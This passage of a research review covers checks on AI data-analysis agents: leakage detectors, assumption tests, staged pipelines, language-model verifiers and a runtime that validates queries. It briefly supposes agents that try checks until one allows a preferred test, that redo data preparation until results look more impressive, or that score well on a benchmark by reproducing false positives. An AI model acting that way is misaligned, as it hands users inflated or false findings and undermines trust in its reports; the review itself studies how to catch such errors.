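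MLE-STAR has a separate data-usage checker for a different silent error, ignoring some of the supplied files. Before the refinements begin, a language model is given the script and the task description and prompted to add any information the script left out. It is also told not to write code that catches errors and continues, so that the program stops if a file fails to load. In nomad2018, a competition about transparent conducting materials, the agent had used the main table but ignored the files describing each material's atomic structure. The prediction error was 0.0591 without the checker and 0.0559 with it, a reduction of about 5%. This comparison also rests on one competition, with a single figure for each condition.

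### Which checker suits an agent's code?

A rule-based checker covers only the leaks and libraries for which someone has written rules. The checker by Yang and colleagues supports five libraries. It doesn't cover time leakage, group leakage or predictors that reveal the outcome, because finding those requires knowing what the data mean. For example, if a predictor column is copied from the outcome row by row, no information moves between rows, so none of the rules flag it. A language model can read the column names and the task description whatever library the code uses, and could catch such a column if prompted to look for it.

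The rule-based checker also gives the same result every time for the same code, and a programmer can trace an alarm to the rule that triggered it. A language model's answer may change between runs or when the provider updates the model. In MLE-STAR, the same model writes and checks the code by default, so it may miss its own mistakes. Reviewer agents that judge a whole analysis can have the same problem.

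Yang and colleagues' checker raised one false alarm in 41, but it was tested on notebooks from 2021, before agents wrote much of this code. In *ML2B*, where language models wrote the submissions, roughly half of a static checker's alarms appear to have been false. Precision measured on people's notebooks may therefore not carry over to an agent's scripts. Nam and colleagues give examples for MLE-STAR's leakage checker but no false alarm rate.

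Code can also hide the flow of data from a checker. Yang and colleagues say theirs is easy to trick, for instance by saving data to a file and loading it again, which an agent may do for ordinary reasons in a long analysis. A language model might connect the saving and loading steps, but a repair limited to one block of code can fail when the parts of a leak are far apart. In Yang and colleagues' notebooks, an average of 293 lines separated the source of a preprocessing leak from the training step.

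Repeated testing leaves even less trace. If an agent scores a model on the test rows twenty times, editing the cell between runs, the final notebook contains a single test, and neither kind of checker can find the other nineteen by reading it. Someone would need to save every version the agent runs and count the tests across all of them. Yang and colleagues' checker takes about three seconds per notebook, so checking every saved version for the other leaks would add little time. When it flags a leak, the agent can move the split, run the script again and report how much the score changes.

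## Should every analysis have to pass assumption checks?

An assumption check tests whether the data suit the statistical test the agent wants to run. Student's t-test, the ordinary two-sample t-test, assumes that the rows are independent, that both groups have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), and that the values in each group roughly follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Levene's test checks for equal variances and the Shapiro-Wilk test checks for normality. In both, the null hypothesis is that the assumption holds, so a small p-value is evidence against the assumption. Neither test checks independence, which depends on how the data were collected. Repeated readings from the same few patients could pass both checks and still make the t-test invalid.

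Researchers often combine the checks into a decision tree. A drug-screening study in zebrafish, *Orthogonal Drug Pooling Enhances Phenotype-Based Discovery of Ocular Antiangiogenic Drugs*, used Student's t-test if the data passed both a normality check and a variance check. If only the variance check failed, it used Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances. If the normality check failed, it used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. A scaffold could easily force an agent to follow this tree. But for comparing two averages, it is usually better to skip the variance check and always run Welch's test.

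### Tea and Tisane

*Tea* (Jun, Daum and colleagues, 2019), a Python library, automates the choice among a wider set of tests, so the user never names one. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to know whether imprisonment was more likely in southern US states in 1960. The analyst declares the data file, the two variables and their types, the study design, any assumptions (here, that the probabilities are normally distributed) and the hypothesis.

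Tea stores each test's preconditions as logical statements. Student's t-test, for instance, requires exactly two groups, independent rows, normality and equal variances. A constraint solver, a program that searches for ways to make a set of logical statements true together, then finds the valid tests:

1. It takes the user's declared assumptions as given.
2. It drops any test whose preconditions contradict them.
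3. It checks the remaining preconditions on the data, for example with Levene's test, and uses each result to rule out further tests.
4. Tea runs every test that survives and lists the results, with the most powerful test first. If none survives, it uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much an estimate varies.

Jun and colleagues tried Tea on 12 textbook examples. It chose the textbook's test in nine. In the other three, it rejected the textbook's test because the data were not normal and chose a rank-based test or the bootstrap instead, but the result was significant either way. Using an unsuitable test could have changed the conclusion in only two of the 12 examples. All 12 textbook results were significant, so the comparison could reveal missed effects but not false positives. Jun and colleagues call Tea conservative because it rejects a test if any precondition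 fails, even slightly.

Tea also relies on what the user declares. It treats all rows as independent unless the user names a column that identifies each participant. An agent that left out the patient column would get a t-test that passes Tea's checks. The bioLeak package has a similar weakness when someone names the wrong grouping column.

*Tisane* (Jun, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to linear models, which predict an outcome from several variables. The paper describes a hypothetical study of 386 adults in 40 exercise groups, where each group follows either a new regimen or a control regimen. An analyst who ignores the groups overstates the evidence. If differences between groups made up 10% of the variation in weight loss, the 386 adults would provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. Adding the group as an ordinary predictor doesn't work either, because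 everyone in a group follows the same regimen and the model can't separate the effect of the regimen from that of the group. The analyst needs a mixed-effects model, which treats differences between groups as random variation.

With Tisane, the analyst declares that adults belong to groups, which measurements describe adults and which describe groups, and how the variables relate. Tisane builds a graph from these statements, derives candidate models, and prompts the analyst with follow-up questions before it writes the code. It suggests possible confounders (variables that could distort the effect of interest), but the analyst decides whether to include them.

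Three researchers tried Tisane on their own work, and one corrected a model before submitting a paper. A later lab study, *rTisane* (2023), found that stating such relationships first improved analysts' models. Both studies involved people who knew their subject, but an agent that answers the follow-up questions itself may have only column names to work from.

### A check changes the error rate

The main objection to checking first is that the check and the test use the same data. A test's 5% false-positive rate applies across all samples. If an analyst runs the test only on samples that passed a check, the rate among those samples can be quite different.

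Suppose two groups have the same true average, but one has 10 people and a standard deviation of 1.6, and the other has 60 people and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the sample averages varies by chance, is √(1.6²/10 + 1²/60), or 0.52. Welch's test estimates this directly. Student's test first pools the two variances into one, which here averages (9 × 1.6² + 59 × 1²)/68, or 1.21, and so gets a standard error of about √(1.21 × (1/10 + 1/60)), or 0.38. The pooled variance mostly reflects the larger, less variable group, so Student's test underestimates the chance variation and finds too many differences. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, simulated this case 50,000 times and found about 15% false positives with Student's test and about 5% with Welch's.

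Now suppose the analyst first checks whether the variances are equal, and uses Welch's test only if the check rejects equality. The middle row below comes from a rough calculation for normal data, with the standard F-test for equal variances as the check.

| Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|
| Always Student's test | about 15% |
| Check the variances, then choose | about 9% |
| Always Welch's test | about 5% |

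The check misses the difference in variability in nearly half of the samples, mostly when the small group happens to look less variable than it is. Student's test then underestimates the chance variation even more, and gives about 17% false positives in those samples. When the check detects the difference, the small group tends to look more variable than it is, so Welch's test gives only 1% or 2% false positives. Checking is therefore better here than always using Student's test, but clearly worse than always using Welch's.

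Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, simulated the same kind of procedure with Levene's test as the check. The procedure failed to keep the false-positive rate at its intended level and usually made the problem worse. The distortion was greater with small samples, slight differences in variance and strict significance thresholds. Zimmerman recommends using Welch's test whenever the group sizes differ, whatever the variances look like.

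Normality checks did less damage in the simulations that Rochon, Gondan and Kieser reported in *To test or not to test* (2012). They drew pairs of equal-sized samples from the same strongly skewed distribution, then ran Student's test if both samples passed a Shapiro-Wilk check and the Mann-Whitney test otherwise. With 30 cases per group, 15% of the pairs that passed gave a false positive. When they instead applied one check to the residuals (each value minus its group's average), 61% did. But such skewed samples rarely pass, so most pairs went to the Mann-Whitney test, and the overall false-positive rate was 4.8% with either check.

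Without any check, Student's test had a false positive rate of 4.7% on the same data, so the check wasn't needed to control false positives. The check could also reduce power. When one skewed distribution had twice the average of the other, Student's test alone detected the difference 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the procedure with the check. Rank tests can be more powerful than Student's test on other data, such as data with many extreme values. Rochon and colleagues conclude that the check is formally incorrect but mostly just unnecessary. Their simulations covered only equal group sizes.

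Checking variances is riskier because, when group sizes and variances are unequal, it often leads the analyst to choose a test with a 15% error rate. In Rochon and colleagues' simulations, both candidate tests had error rates near 5%, so the choice between them mattered much less. Zimmerman and Zumbo estimate that even running both Student's test and the Mann-Whitney test, and reporting whichever was significant, would typically produce only about 5.5% or 6% false positives.

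### Too weak in small samples, too strict in large ones

Requiring every analysis to pass such checks would often block the wrong ones, because a check is weakest in small samples, where the assumption matters most. With 10 normally distributed values in each group, an F-test detects standard deviations that differ by a factor of 1.5 only about one time in five. With 1,000 in each group, it detects a factor of 1.1 about 85% of the time, although that difference barely affects Student's t-test when the groups are equal in size.

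*Emotion regulation strategies and mental wellbeing among Chinese college students during COVID-19* compared survey responses from 5,246 students in confined areas with those from 7,863 in unconfined areas. All five variables failed a normality check in both groups, so the study used the Mann-Whitney test. The check measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and a normal one. With thousands of people, a gap of one or two percentage points is enough to reject normality. The gaps here were larger, at 13 to 23 points, but averages of thousands of values are close to normally distributed even when the values themselves are not. Welch's test would probably have been fine, and it would have compared the groups' averages.

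Checks of the same assumption can also disagree. *aiPlato* (2026), an evaluation of a physics tutoring system, ran three normality tests on its groups of students. The Shapiro-Wilk test narrowly rejected normality in two groups, and the other two tests rejected it in none. After running a rank-based test as well, the study kept its original method, analysis of variance. That may have been sensible, but an agent with the same freedom could keep trying checks until one allowed the test it preferred.

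### Alternatives to checking first

Analysts can instead rely on knowledge from outside the data. Before seeing any results, they usually know whether patients gave repeated readings, whether the groups differ in size, and whether the outcome is one that is nearly always skewed, such as waiting time. Rochon and colleagues suggest using earlier trials or pilot studies to judge normality. Plots are also useful, especially for finding typing errors and impossible values. But if an analyst switches tests because of a plot, the choice still depends on the data, and its effect on the error rate is harder to calculate because there is no written rule to simulate.

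Another option is to use a test that needs fewer assumptions from the start. Welch's test loses little power compared with Student's test when the groups are about equal in size, but it loses more when one group is small. With groups of 10 and 60 and equal population variances, if Student's test would detect an effect 80% of the time, Welch's test would detect it about 74% of the time. That loss is often acceptable because Welch's test keeps false positives near 5% when the variances differ.

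A permutation test doesn't require normally distributed data. The software shuffles the group labels thousands of times, recalculates the difference in averages each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real difference. In a randomized experiment, this imitates the original random assignment, so it gives a valid test of whether the treatment had no effect on anyone. The shuffling has to match the design. In the exercise study, the researchers assigned whole groups to each regimen, so the software would have to shuffle whole groups. Outside randomized experiments, a permutation test on the plain difference in averages has the same problem as Student's test when the groups differ in both size and variance. Using Welch's t statistic instead largely fixes this in larger samples.

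The decision tree makes the Mann-Whitney test look like a more reliable fallback than it is. Zimmerman (2004), in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that unequal variances could raise the test's false-positive rate in skewed data, even with equal group sizes. The test may also mislead an analyst who wants to compare averages, because two distributions can have the same average but different typical ranks.

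A team that wants checks can fix the whole decision rule in advance, including which check to run and at what threshold. Before the agent starts, the team can simulate the procedure on artificial data with no effect to measure its false-positive rate. Jun and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Tea programs to register their plans in advance. Fixing the rule prevents the agent from choosing whichever check gives a favorable result, but the rule can still be a bad one. The variance check above would give about 9% false positives even if it were fixed in advance, and Sargsyan's case study used an invalid cross-validated t-test.

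### Do agents reach better conclusions when they check?

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on data from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent gets a dataset and a hypothesis and must choose a test, compute a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. GPT-5.4, since superseded, reached the reference decision in 93% of the easy tasks but only 58% of the hard ones. In 31% of the hard tasks, it also reported a p-value close to the reference.

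In one of their examples, the question is whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values create an apparent association. GPT-5.4 flagged these outliers but still ran a linear regression and reported a significant result, while a rank-based test showed no significant association.

Miao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, in two ways, separately and together. In one, the model learned to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed a fixed workflow that always checked assumptions before choosing a method. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks itself and training reinforced the attempts that scored well. The score depended mostly on how close the p-value was to the reference.

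| Training | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Right decision and close p-value, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 38% | 13% |
| Imitation of the workflow | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 52% | 25% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87% | 63% | 31% |

Learning the workflow alone did not improve the decisions. The drop on easy tasks could be chance, since results varied considerably between runs. The model did better when it learned the workflow before reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone, so the example analyses did help. But the examples also taught the model to write R code and finish a task. In a comparison of single runs over all 425 tasks, the fully trained model had 36 operational failures, down from 185, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 50 to 29. No version of the training removed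 just the assumption checks, so their contribution is unknown.

The scoring also favours one view of how to choose a test. In one training task, 200 web requests go to two server pools. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.018 and counts as correct, while Welch's test gives p = 0.071 and counts as wrong. Both tests are defensible, because Mann-Whitney compares ranks and Welch's compares averages. For a simulated task, the reference answer is the preferred test's output on that dataset, even if the simulation contained no real effect. A model can therefore score well by reproducing a false positive, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent's procedure produces one.

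An analysis can also go wrong after the right test is chosen. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model was given the same question about an average 100 times. It chose the right test every time, so a requirement to name a suitable test would have passed all 100 runs. But it got the test statistic, p-value or critical region right in only 72 runs and stated the right conclusion in context in 76.

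Some systems already build the choice of test into their workflow. In *VERITAS* (2026), which tests hypotheses about medical images, agents choose among standard, rank-based and survival tests according to the type of outcome and its distribution. But no one appears to have run the same agent with and without a required assumption check and compared its conclusions. That experiment would need simulated data with known effects, so that researchers could count false positives and missed effects. It should also include an agent that uses Welch's test by default, since a required check might work better than no rule but worse than a better default.

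## Do staged pipelines with tests between stages reduce errors?

A staged pipeline divides an analysis into steps, such as cleaning the data and fitting a model, and tests the output of each step before the agent starts the next. Agents finish far more tasks with these tests than without them. There is much less evidence that the tests reduce silent errors, because most check the form of a table rather than whether it answers the question.

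### AutoKaggle's six phases

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for Kaggle competitions with six phases: understanding the task, a first look at the data, cleaning, a closer look, feature engineering (making new predictor columns from existing ones) and modelling. In the first phase, a Reader agent summarises the competition. In later phases, a Planner sets out up to four tasks, a Developer writes and runs the code, a Reviewer scores the other agents' work, and a Summarizer reports on the phase. The Developer ran on GPT-4o, the Planner on GPT-4o or o1-mini, and the others on GPT-4o mini, all since superseded.

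The cleaning, feature-engineering and modelling phases each end with unit tests, short programs that each check one property of the output. A phase runs as follows:

1. The Developer writes the code and runs it.
2. If the code crashes, the Developer uses the error message to find and repair the faulty part. After three errors, it can start again from scratch.
3. Once the code runs, the scaffold runs the unit tests. If one fails, the Developer gets the reason and tries to fix the code.
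4. After five unsuccessful attempts, the agents repeat the phase, taking the earlier failures into account. After three such rounds, the whole run counts as a failure.

A run that can't pass the tests therefore ends in open failure.

### What a passing table proves

Each test establishes something useful but leaves room for a related error.

| Test | What a pass establishes | An error that also passes |
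|---|---|---|
| No missing values | Every cell has an entry | The agent filled hundreds of gaps with the same guess |
| No duplicate rows within a file | All rows in that file differ | The same row is in both the training and the test file |
| Same predictor columns in both files | The trained model can run on the test file | A column has different units in the two files |
| Submission has the right rows and columns | Every case has a prediction | The predictions are no better than guesses |

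Li and colleagues' worked example, a competition to predict who survived the Titanic, contains several errors that the tests miss. In one, the cleaning code removes the Cabin column, which is empty for 687 of the 891 training passengers. The feature-engineering code is supposed to work out each passenger's deck from the cabin number, but with the column gone, it labels every deck "Unknown". The new column passes the tests because it has no gaps and is in both files. The modelling code later drops it, so the only harm is the lost information.

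Two cleaning steps also interact badly. The code first fills 177 missing passenger ages with the median, which narrows the interquartile range to 22 to 35. It then limits ages to within 1.5 times that range of the quartiles, so every age below 2.5 becomes 2.5 and every age above 54.5 becomes 54.5. The resulting column passes every test, even though the narrower range caused the code to alter more real ages than it would have on the original data.

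The plan for the same example calls for scaling the training and test files separately "to prevent data leakage". This does prevent leakage, but the same scaled value then corresponds to different original values in the two files. The invented ages below illustrate this, with each file scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| File | Real age | Scaled age |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 0 |
| Training | 40 | 0.5 |
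| Training | 60 | 1 |
| Test | 40 | 0 |
| Test | 60 | 0.5 |
| Test | 80 | 1 |

If the files keep only the scaled ages, the model will treat the 40-year-old in the test file as a 20-year-old. A full-sized version of these files would pass all of AutoKaggle's tests for cleaning and feature engineering. The harm is small when both files are random samples of the same population, but it can be large when the test rows come from a later year or another hospital. Scaling both files by the training file's minimum and maximum would give the test passengers scaled ages of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

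A unit test can check for separate scaling because the correct result doesn't depend on the question. A test for the right comparison is harder to write in advance. A table that wrongly includes trial accounts can have no gaps, no duplicates and matching columns, and only someone who knows that the user wanted paying customers would think to test for trial accounts. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) describes a similar agent with hand-written tests that work for any competition because they check the expected format. Its developers acknowledge that such tests can't cover everything and suggest letting the agent write extra ones for each competition. But an agent that has misread the question would probably repeat the misreading in its tests.

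Unit tests can also reject valid tables. A survey with three yes-or-no questions and no ID column has only eight possible complete rows, so a test that bans duplicate rows would reject any such survey with more than eight complete responses. An agent that has to pass the test might delete nearly all the responses in a large survey.

### Tests, retries and ready-made code

When Li and colleagues removed the unit tests in four competitions, the share of runs that produced a valid submission fell from 85% to 10%. If they ran each competition five times, as in the main experiment, that is a drop from 17 of 20 runs to 2.

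A failed test can stop a run, but it also gives the Developer an explanation and another attempt. Without the tests, an agent that forgot to save the cleaned test file, for example, would carry on until a later phase crashed.

The experiment provides little evidence about silent errors. A run counted as complete if it produced a file that Kaggle would accept, and the modelling tests check for such a file. The quality of the predictions may hardly have changed. Li and colleagues publish a combined score that averages completion rate and predictive performance, from which the performance can be calculated. On the Titanic data, accuracy was about 0.76 without unit tests and 0.78 with them, although the first figure seems to rest on a single completed run.

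Retries were as necessary as the tests. When Li and colleagues allowed no debugging, the pipeline succeeded only once, on the Titanic data. Allowing five attempts helped a great deal, but the benefit levelled off at around ten. AutoKaggle also supplies a library of functions that people wrote and tested beforehand, for jobs such as filling in missing values and encoding categories. Without it, the completion rate was 58%, compared with 85% for the full system. The tests therefore account for only part of AutoKaggle's success, and they help only if the agent can respond to them.

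### A language model as the gate

Several of the researchers behind MLE-STAR took a different approach to checking. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, use a language model to judge whether the work so far is enough to answer the user's question. The system works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, an agent writes a short program for each data file that describes its contents.
2. A planner proposes one step, and a coder writes and runs the code for the plan so far.
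3. A verifier receives the question, the plan, the code and its output, and judges the plan sufficient or insufficient.
4. If the plan is insufficient, a router decides whether to add a step or replace a faulty one. To replace a step, the system deletes it and everything after it, then plans again from that point.

The verifier could detect that a query had left out the filter on trial accounts, which a test for missing values would not. But it can also approve a wrong answer, and Yan and colleagues found many silent errors in DS-STAR's failed runs. The system stops after 20 rounds and answers from its current plan, even if the verifier has not approved any plan. Reporting a failure at that point would be safer for the user.

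Nam and colleagues tested the parts of the system on DABStep, a benchmark of questions that require combining several data files. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded.

| Version | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Full DS-STAR | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| Without file descriptions | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| Without the verifier | 83.3% | 34.7% |
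| Without the router | 79.2% | 40.0% |

On hard tasks, describing the files to the agent helped more than checking its plan. Removing the file descriptions lowered performance by about 18 percentage points, while removing the verifier lowered it by about 11.

Even the 11 points can't all be credited to the verifier's judgement. Without the verifier, the agent wrote the whole plan at once and accepted it as soon as the code ran, so removing the verifier also removed the step-by-step planning and most of the extra attempts. The full system needed an average of 5.6 rounds on hard tasks, and its accuracy rose as Nam and colleagues raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same number of model calls. The version without a verifier could use its calls to write several complete plans and choose the most common answer.

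Extra steps don't guarantee better answers, though. ReAct, a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, got only 10% of the hard tasks right with the same model, slightly less than the model alone. That comparison doesn't control for computation either, but it suggests that how the agent uses its extra steps matters.

### Returning to an earlier step

AutoKaggle can repeat a phase but can't return to one it has finished. An agent that discovers during feature engineering that it needs the Cabin column can't undo the cleaning step that removed it.

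*GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) looks for genes whose activity is associated with a disease or other trait. Experts write guidelines in ordinary language, and an agent divides them into steps. At each point, the agent can move on, revise a step, skip one or return to an earlier one. If it returns, the system restores both the data and the agent's working context to their earlier state, so mistakes made since then don't carry over. A separate agent reviews the code and can send it back for revision. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, OpenAI's o3 reviewed it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered biological questions, though all three models have since been superseded.

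This flexibility is useful because gene data come in many formats. Converting probe codes to gene names, for example, is necessary for one common type of measurement but not for every file. But an agent that can skip steps can skip one that matters. It could also go back after seeing the final list of genes and keep changing the data preparation until the list looked more impressive. A team that lets agents go back should at least record each return and the reason for it.

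GenoMAS achieved an F1 score of 60% on a benchmark of 1,384 gene-trait problems. F1, the benchmark's main measure, combines the share of reported genes that are in the reference answer with the share of reference genes that the system found. The score reflects the whole system, including its expert guidelines and three different models, so it doesn't show how much the ability to return to earlier steps contributed.

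### Instructions from a specialist field

*NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for research with geographical data that relies more on specialist instructions. Random cross-validation is often misleading with such data because neighbouring places tend to be alike. A model can predict a held-out district from the districts around it and appear to work better than it would in a new area. NORA's instructions include a warning against random cross-validation and guidance on when to hold out whole blocks of neighbouring places instead. In a study of crime in 169 Atlanta census tracts, the agent used five such blocks and left a gap two tracts wide between the training and held-out areas. Zhou and colleagues attribute this choice to the instructions.

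None of AutoKaggle's unit tests would have required this, since a random split also produces a valid table. But the instructions are only advice. NORA uses guards for other purposes, such as blocking commands that delete files. Separate agents also review the work without seeing the reasoning of the agent that produced it. In the Atlanta study, this review led the agent to correct a mistake in how it used a statistics library.

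Another of Zhou and colleagues' case studies shows that such a system can still miss gaps in its data. The agent used street photographs to estimate the height of ground floors in North Wildwood, a flood-prone town in New Jersey. It took its list of 1,078 buildings from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, and didn't detect that many of the town's buildings were missing from it. As a result, it missed about 80 usable photographs, and the gap affected all the later statistics. This happened even though NORA's instructions include checks on geographical coverage and the researcher intervened about a dozen times during the project. A check for blank fields can pass when whole buildings are missing, but comparing the list with the official property records would have revealed the gap.

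### When a language model judges the result

DS-STAR's accuracy figures come from questions with known answers, but Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) had no such answers for most of what they measured in *PublicAgent*. PublicAgent has separate agents to clarify a question, find public data, analyse it and write a report. Using 50 questions and five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, they removed one agent at a time and gave its work to a coordinating agent. A language model then compared the reports from the full and reduced systems without being told which was which.

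The judge's criteria could miss many silent errors. "Factual consistency" means that a report doesn't contradict itself and that its claims match its own evidence. A wrong number can meet that standard if the report uses it consistently. This could easily happen in one of Montazeri and colleagues' own examples, which calculates the share of adults with high blood pressure. Their formula divides the number of cases by everyone in the dataset, while their code divides by adults only. If the dataset had 800 adults, 256 of them with high blood pressure, and 200 children without it, the code would give 32% and the formula about 26%, and a report based on either figure could be consistent.

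The completeness criterion favours the full system more directly. It is based on which report better covers clarification of the question, data sources, analysis and conclusions, which are close to the jobs of PublicAgent's four agents. A system with an agent for each job is likely to do well on it even if its numbers are no more accurate.

When GPT-4o mini was tested with and without the analysis agent, the full system won 88% of the comparisons on completeness but only 42% on factual consistency. Ties count as half a win, so the judge slightly preferred the reports produced without the agent on factual consistency, although with 50 questions this could be chance. Montazeri and colleagues interpret the 42% as evidence that GPT-4o mini especially needs the analysis agent to get its facts right. Averaged over all four criteria, the full system won about 70% of the comparisons, which hides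 the lack of any measured gain in factual consistency.

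## Can a runtime check each step as the agent takes it?

The tests in a staged pipeline run only after the agent finishes a phase. A runtime, the software that carries out each operation an agent requests, can intervene earlier. For example, it can check a database query against what it has recorded about the data and block the query if the two conflict.

### Crashes, retries and cost

Many agent frameworks track tool crashes, retries and spending to check whether a run seems to be going well. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied how such signs relate to changed results. On 32 tasks with attached files, they compared runs on clean data with runs on data they had corrupted, for example by swapping table columns or changing a unit. The models were GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, all since superseded.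 The table covers 614 pairs of runs.

| Steps the agents took | Final outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Different | 15.3% |
| Different | Same | 40.3% |
| Different | Different | 39.9% |
| Nearly the same | Same | 4.5% |

A monitor that looks for crashes and retries would miss the 15.3%. In one of these cases, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave some fractions out of a list, although they called the same tools in the same order as they had without it. Such runs also cost about the same as the clean ones. The monitor might raise false alarms about the 40.3%. When stray symbols appeared in a spreadsheet's number cells, for instance, the agents took nine steps instead of three but reached the same answer.

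Mazhar and colleagues inferred this from the logs and did not run a monitor. The shares would change with other agents or other kinds of corruption. A run counted as "same outcome" if it agreed with the clean run, which could itself have been wrong.

Error messages don't help detect silent errors either. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The model answered each question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

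| What the model received | Right | Silent error | No valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25 | 46 | 19 |
| Question and a description of the dataset's codes | 46 | 23 | 21 |
| The same, plus up to two retries with error messages | 69 | 21 | 0 |
| The same, plus up to two retries without error messages | 69 | 18 | 3 |

Retries removed nearly all the open failures but few of the silent errors, and the error messages did not increase the number of right answers. Many of the open failures were trivial. Of the 21 in the second row, 15 occurred because a safety checker rejected the program for importing `sys`, a standard Python module. The description of the dataset halved the number of silent errors, mainly by reducing wrong filters from 39 to 4.

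*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), in which agents build simulated factories, reports a similar limit. Requiring each simulation to build and run caught none of 30 silent errors. Eight checks on the simulation's behaviour, such as whether it loses or creates items, flagged 16 of them but missed errors that came from misreading the specification. This result may overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers wrote them after learning how the agents failed, and half of the 30 errors were the same mistake.

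### Checking a query against the data

Yan and colleagues built a runtime called RADAR that checks an agent's operations against records of the data. It first searches the files for material relevant to the question and records which parts it has inspected. The agent can then use eight types of operation. "Scan" loads a table, "Probe" lists the values in chosen columns, "Query" runs SQL and "Answer" submits the result. The other four find files, run shell commands, stack tables and run Python. For a query, the agent must write the SQL and name the input tables and the output. After each operation, the runtime records what came back, such as column names and row counts.

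When the agent submits a query, the runtime goes through its checks one at a time:

1. It skips a check that doesn't cover this form of SQL.
2. It looks up the observations that the check needs, and skips the check if they are missing or incomplete.
3. If the observations contradict the query, it rejects the query and returns the evidence with suggestions for a revision.
4. If no check rejects the query, it runs it.

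Suppose the agent wants American customers and writes `country = 'United States'`, but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Without a check, the query runs and matches nothing, so a count of American customers comes back as 0. RADAR can reject the filter only after Probe has listed every value in the column. The list is complete if it has no repeats and its length equals the number of distinct non-blank values in the column. That number must also be above zero and within the runtime's limit on how many values it will list. Here the list has both values, so the runtime rejects the query and returns them to the agent, which can then write "USA".

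If the agent has seen only a preview of the table, the runtime allows the query even if the preview shows only "USA" and "Canada", because "United States" could still appear further down. The check also never applies to columns with more than τ distinct values, so it may not cover a column of customer names.

The rule could also reject a correct query. If someone asks how many customers are in Mexico, the right answer is 0, but the filter `country = 'Mexico'` fails the same check. The agent can still read the list and submit 0, so in this case the false alarm only adds a step.

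Another check covers joins. One task was to show two top-five rankings side by side. An agent without RADAR joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a normal-looking table with 25 rows. In the run with RADAR, the system had the size of both tables on record and rejected the join. It required either a pairing condition or an explicit request for every combination, and the agent then matched the rows by rank.

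When an apparent problem could be legitimate, RADAR gives feedback and lets the agent decide what to do. For example, a filter or join that returns no rows may be correct, so the runtime reports the values and join keys involved. If a query crashes, a language model can try to repair the SQL, but the runtime rejects any repair that uses different data sources.

All these checks concern data handling. None of them tests whether a t-test suits the data or counts how many hypotheses the agent has tried. The checks on filters and joins work on SQL, so they would presumably miss the same faulty join written in Python.

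### Fewer silent errors, mostly of one kind

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, which has a language model judge the whole plan after each round. Both systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: 104 from KramaBench, 500 from DA-Code and 450 from DABStep.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Undelivered results | 84 | 24 |
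| Silent errors as a share of deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors as a share of deliveries | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope or selection errors as a share of deliveries | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Transformation errors, such as the faulty join, fell from about 120 to about 38. This drop accounts for roughly 80 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided. Scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to about 161. The forgotten filter on trial accounts would belong to this group, and nothing in the runtime's records contradicts a query that leaves it out.

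Switching off runtime validation raised RADAR's silent errors from 289 to 377. This removed the rejections, feedback and automatic repairs together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rejections contributed. Removing the initial evidence from the files had a larger effect, raising the number to 409. Necula's dataset descriptions and DS-STAR's file descriptions also suggest that giving the agent better information about the data can prevent at least as many errors as checking its work.

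The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it left out partly wrong answers that earned some credit and right answers that came from a faulty computation. Dutta and Moharir found the second kind to be common in database queries. Yan and colleagues also audited their own system, so an independent count would be useful.

Even with its checks, RADAR cost less and ran faster than two similar agents on KramaBench. It cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks and took an average of 89 seconds per task. DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds. The best-scoring alternative, smolagents Deep Research, cost $6.38 and took 636 seconds. RADAR scored 0.723 out of 1, against 0.532 for smolagents.

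RADAR also outscored the next best system with other models, by 0.738 to 0.610 with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.460 to 0.359 with the much older GPT-4.1-mini. But these are benchmark scores, and Yan and colleagues give no counts of silent errors for those models.

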